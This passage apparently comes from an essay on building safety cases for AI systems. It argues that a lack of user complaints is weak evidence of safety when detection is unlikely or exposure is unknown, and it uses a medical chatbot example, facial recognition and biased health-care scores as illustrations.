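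The same applies if the developer has no positive lower bound on d, either because an audit found harms but no complaints about them or because nobody has looked. It also applies if the developer doesn't know its exposure, as when Amazon could not say how many police forces used its facial recognition, or if the harms show up only in comparisons of large groups, like the lower risk scores that the health-care software gave to Black patients. In these cases the developer could still describe its complaint channel in the safety case as a way of finding problems, without treating a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

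According to Omron, IEC 61508 allows designers to use existing software that has no historical data if they rely on analysis and testing instead, but does not count this as showing the software is proven in use. To check for the slow kidney damage, the developer could have pharmacists test the chatbot on every combination known to cause it, and compare the medical records of consenting users with those of similar people who never used the chatbot.

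A developer who leaves the absence of complaints out of a safety case should still include any complaints it receives. For example, if a kidney specialist writes that the chatbot approved the medicines that injured a patient, the letter belongs in the safety case. If the detection probability is one in a million, the letter is also a reason to look urgently for other injured patients.
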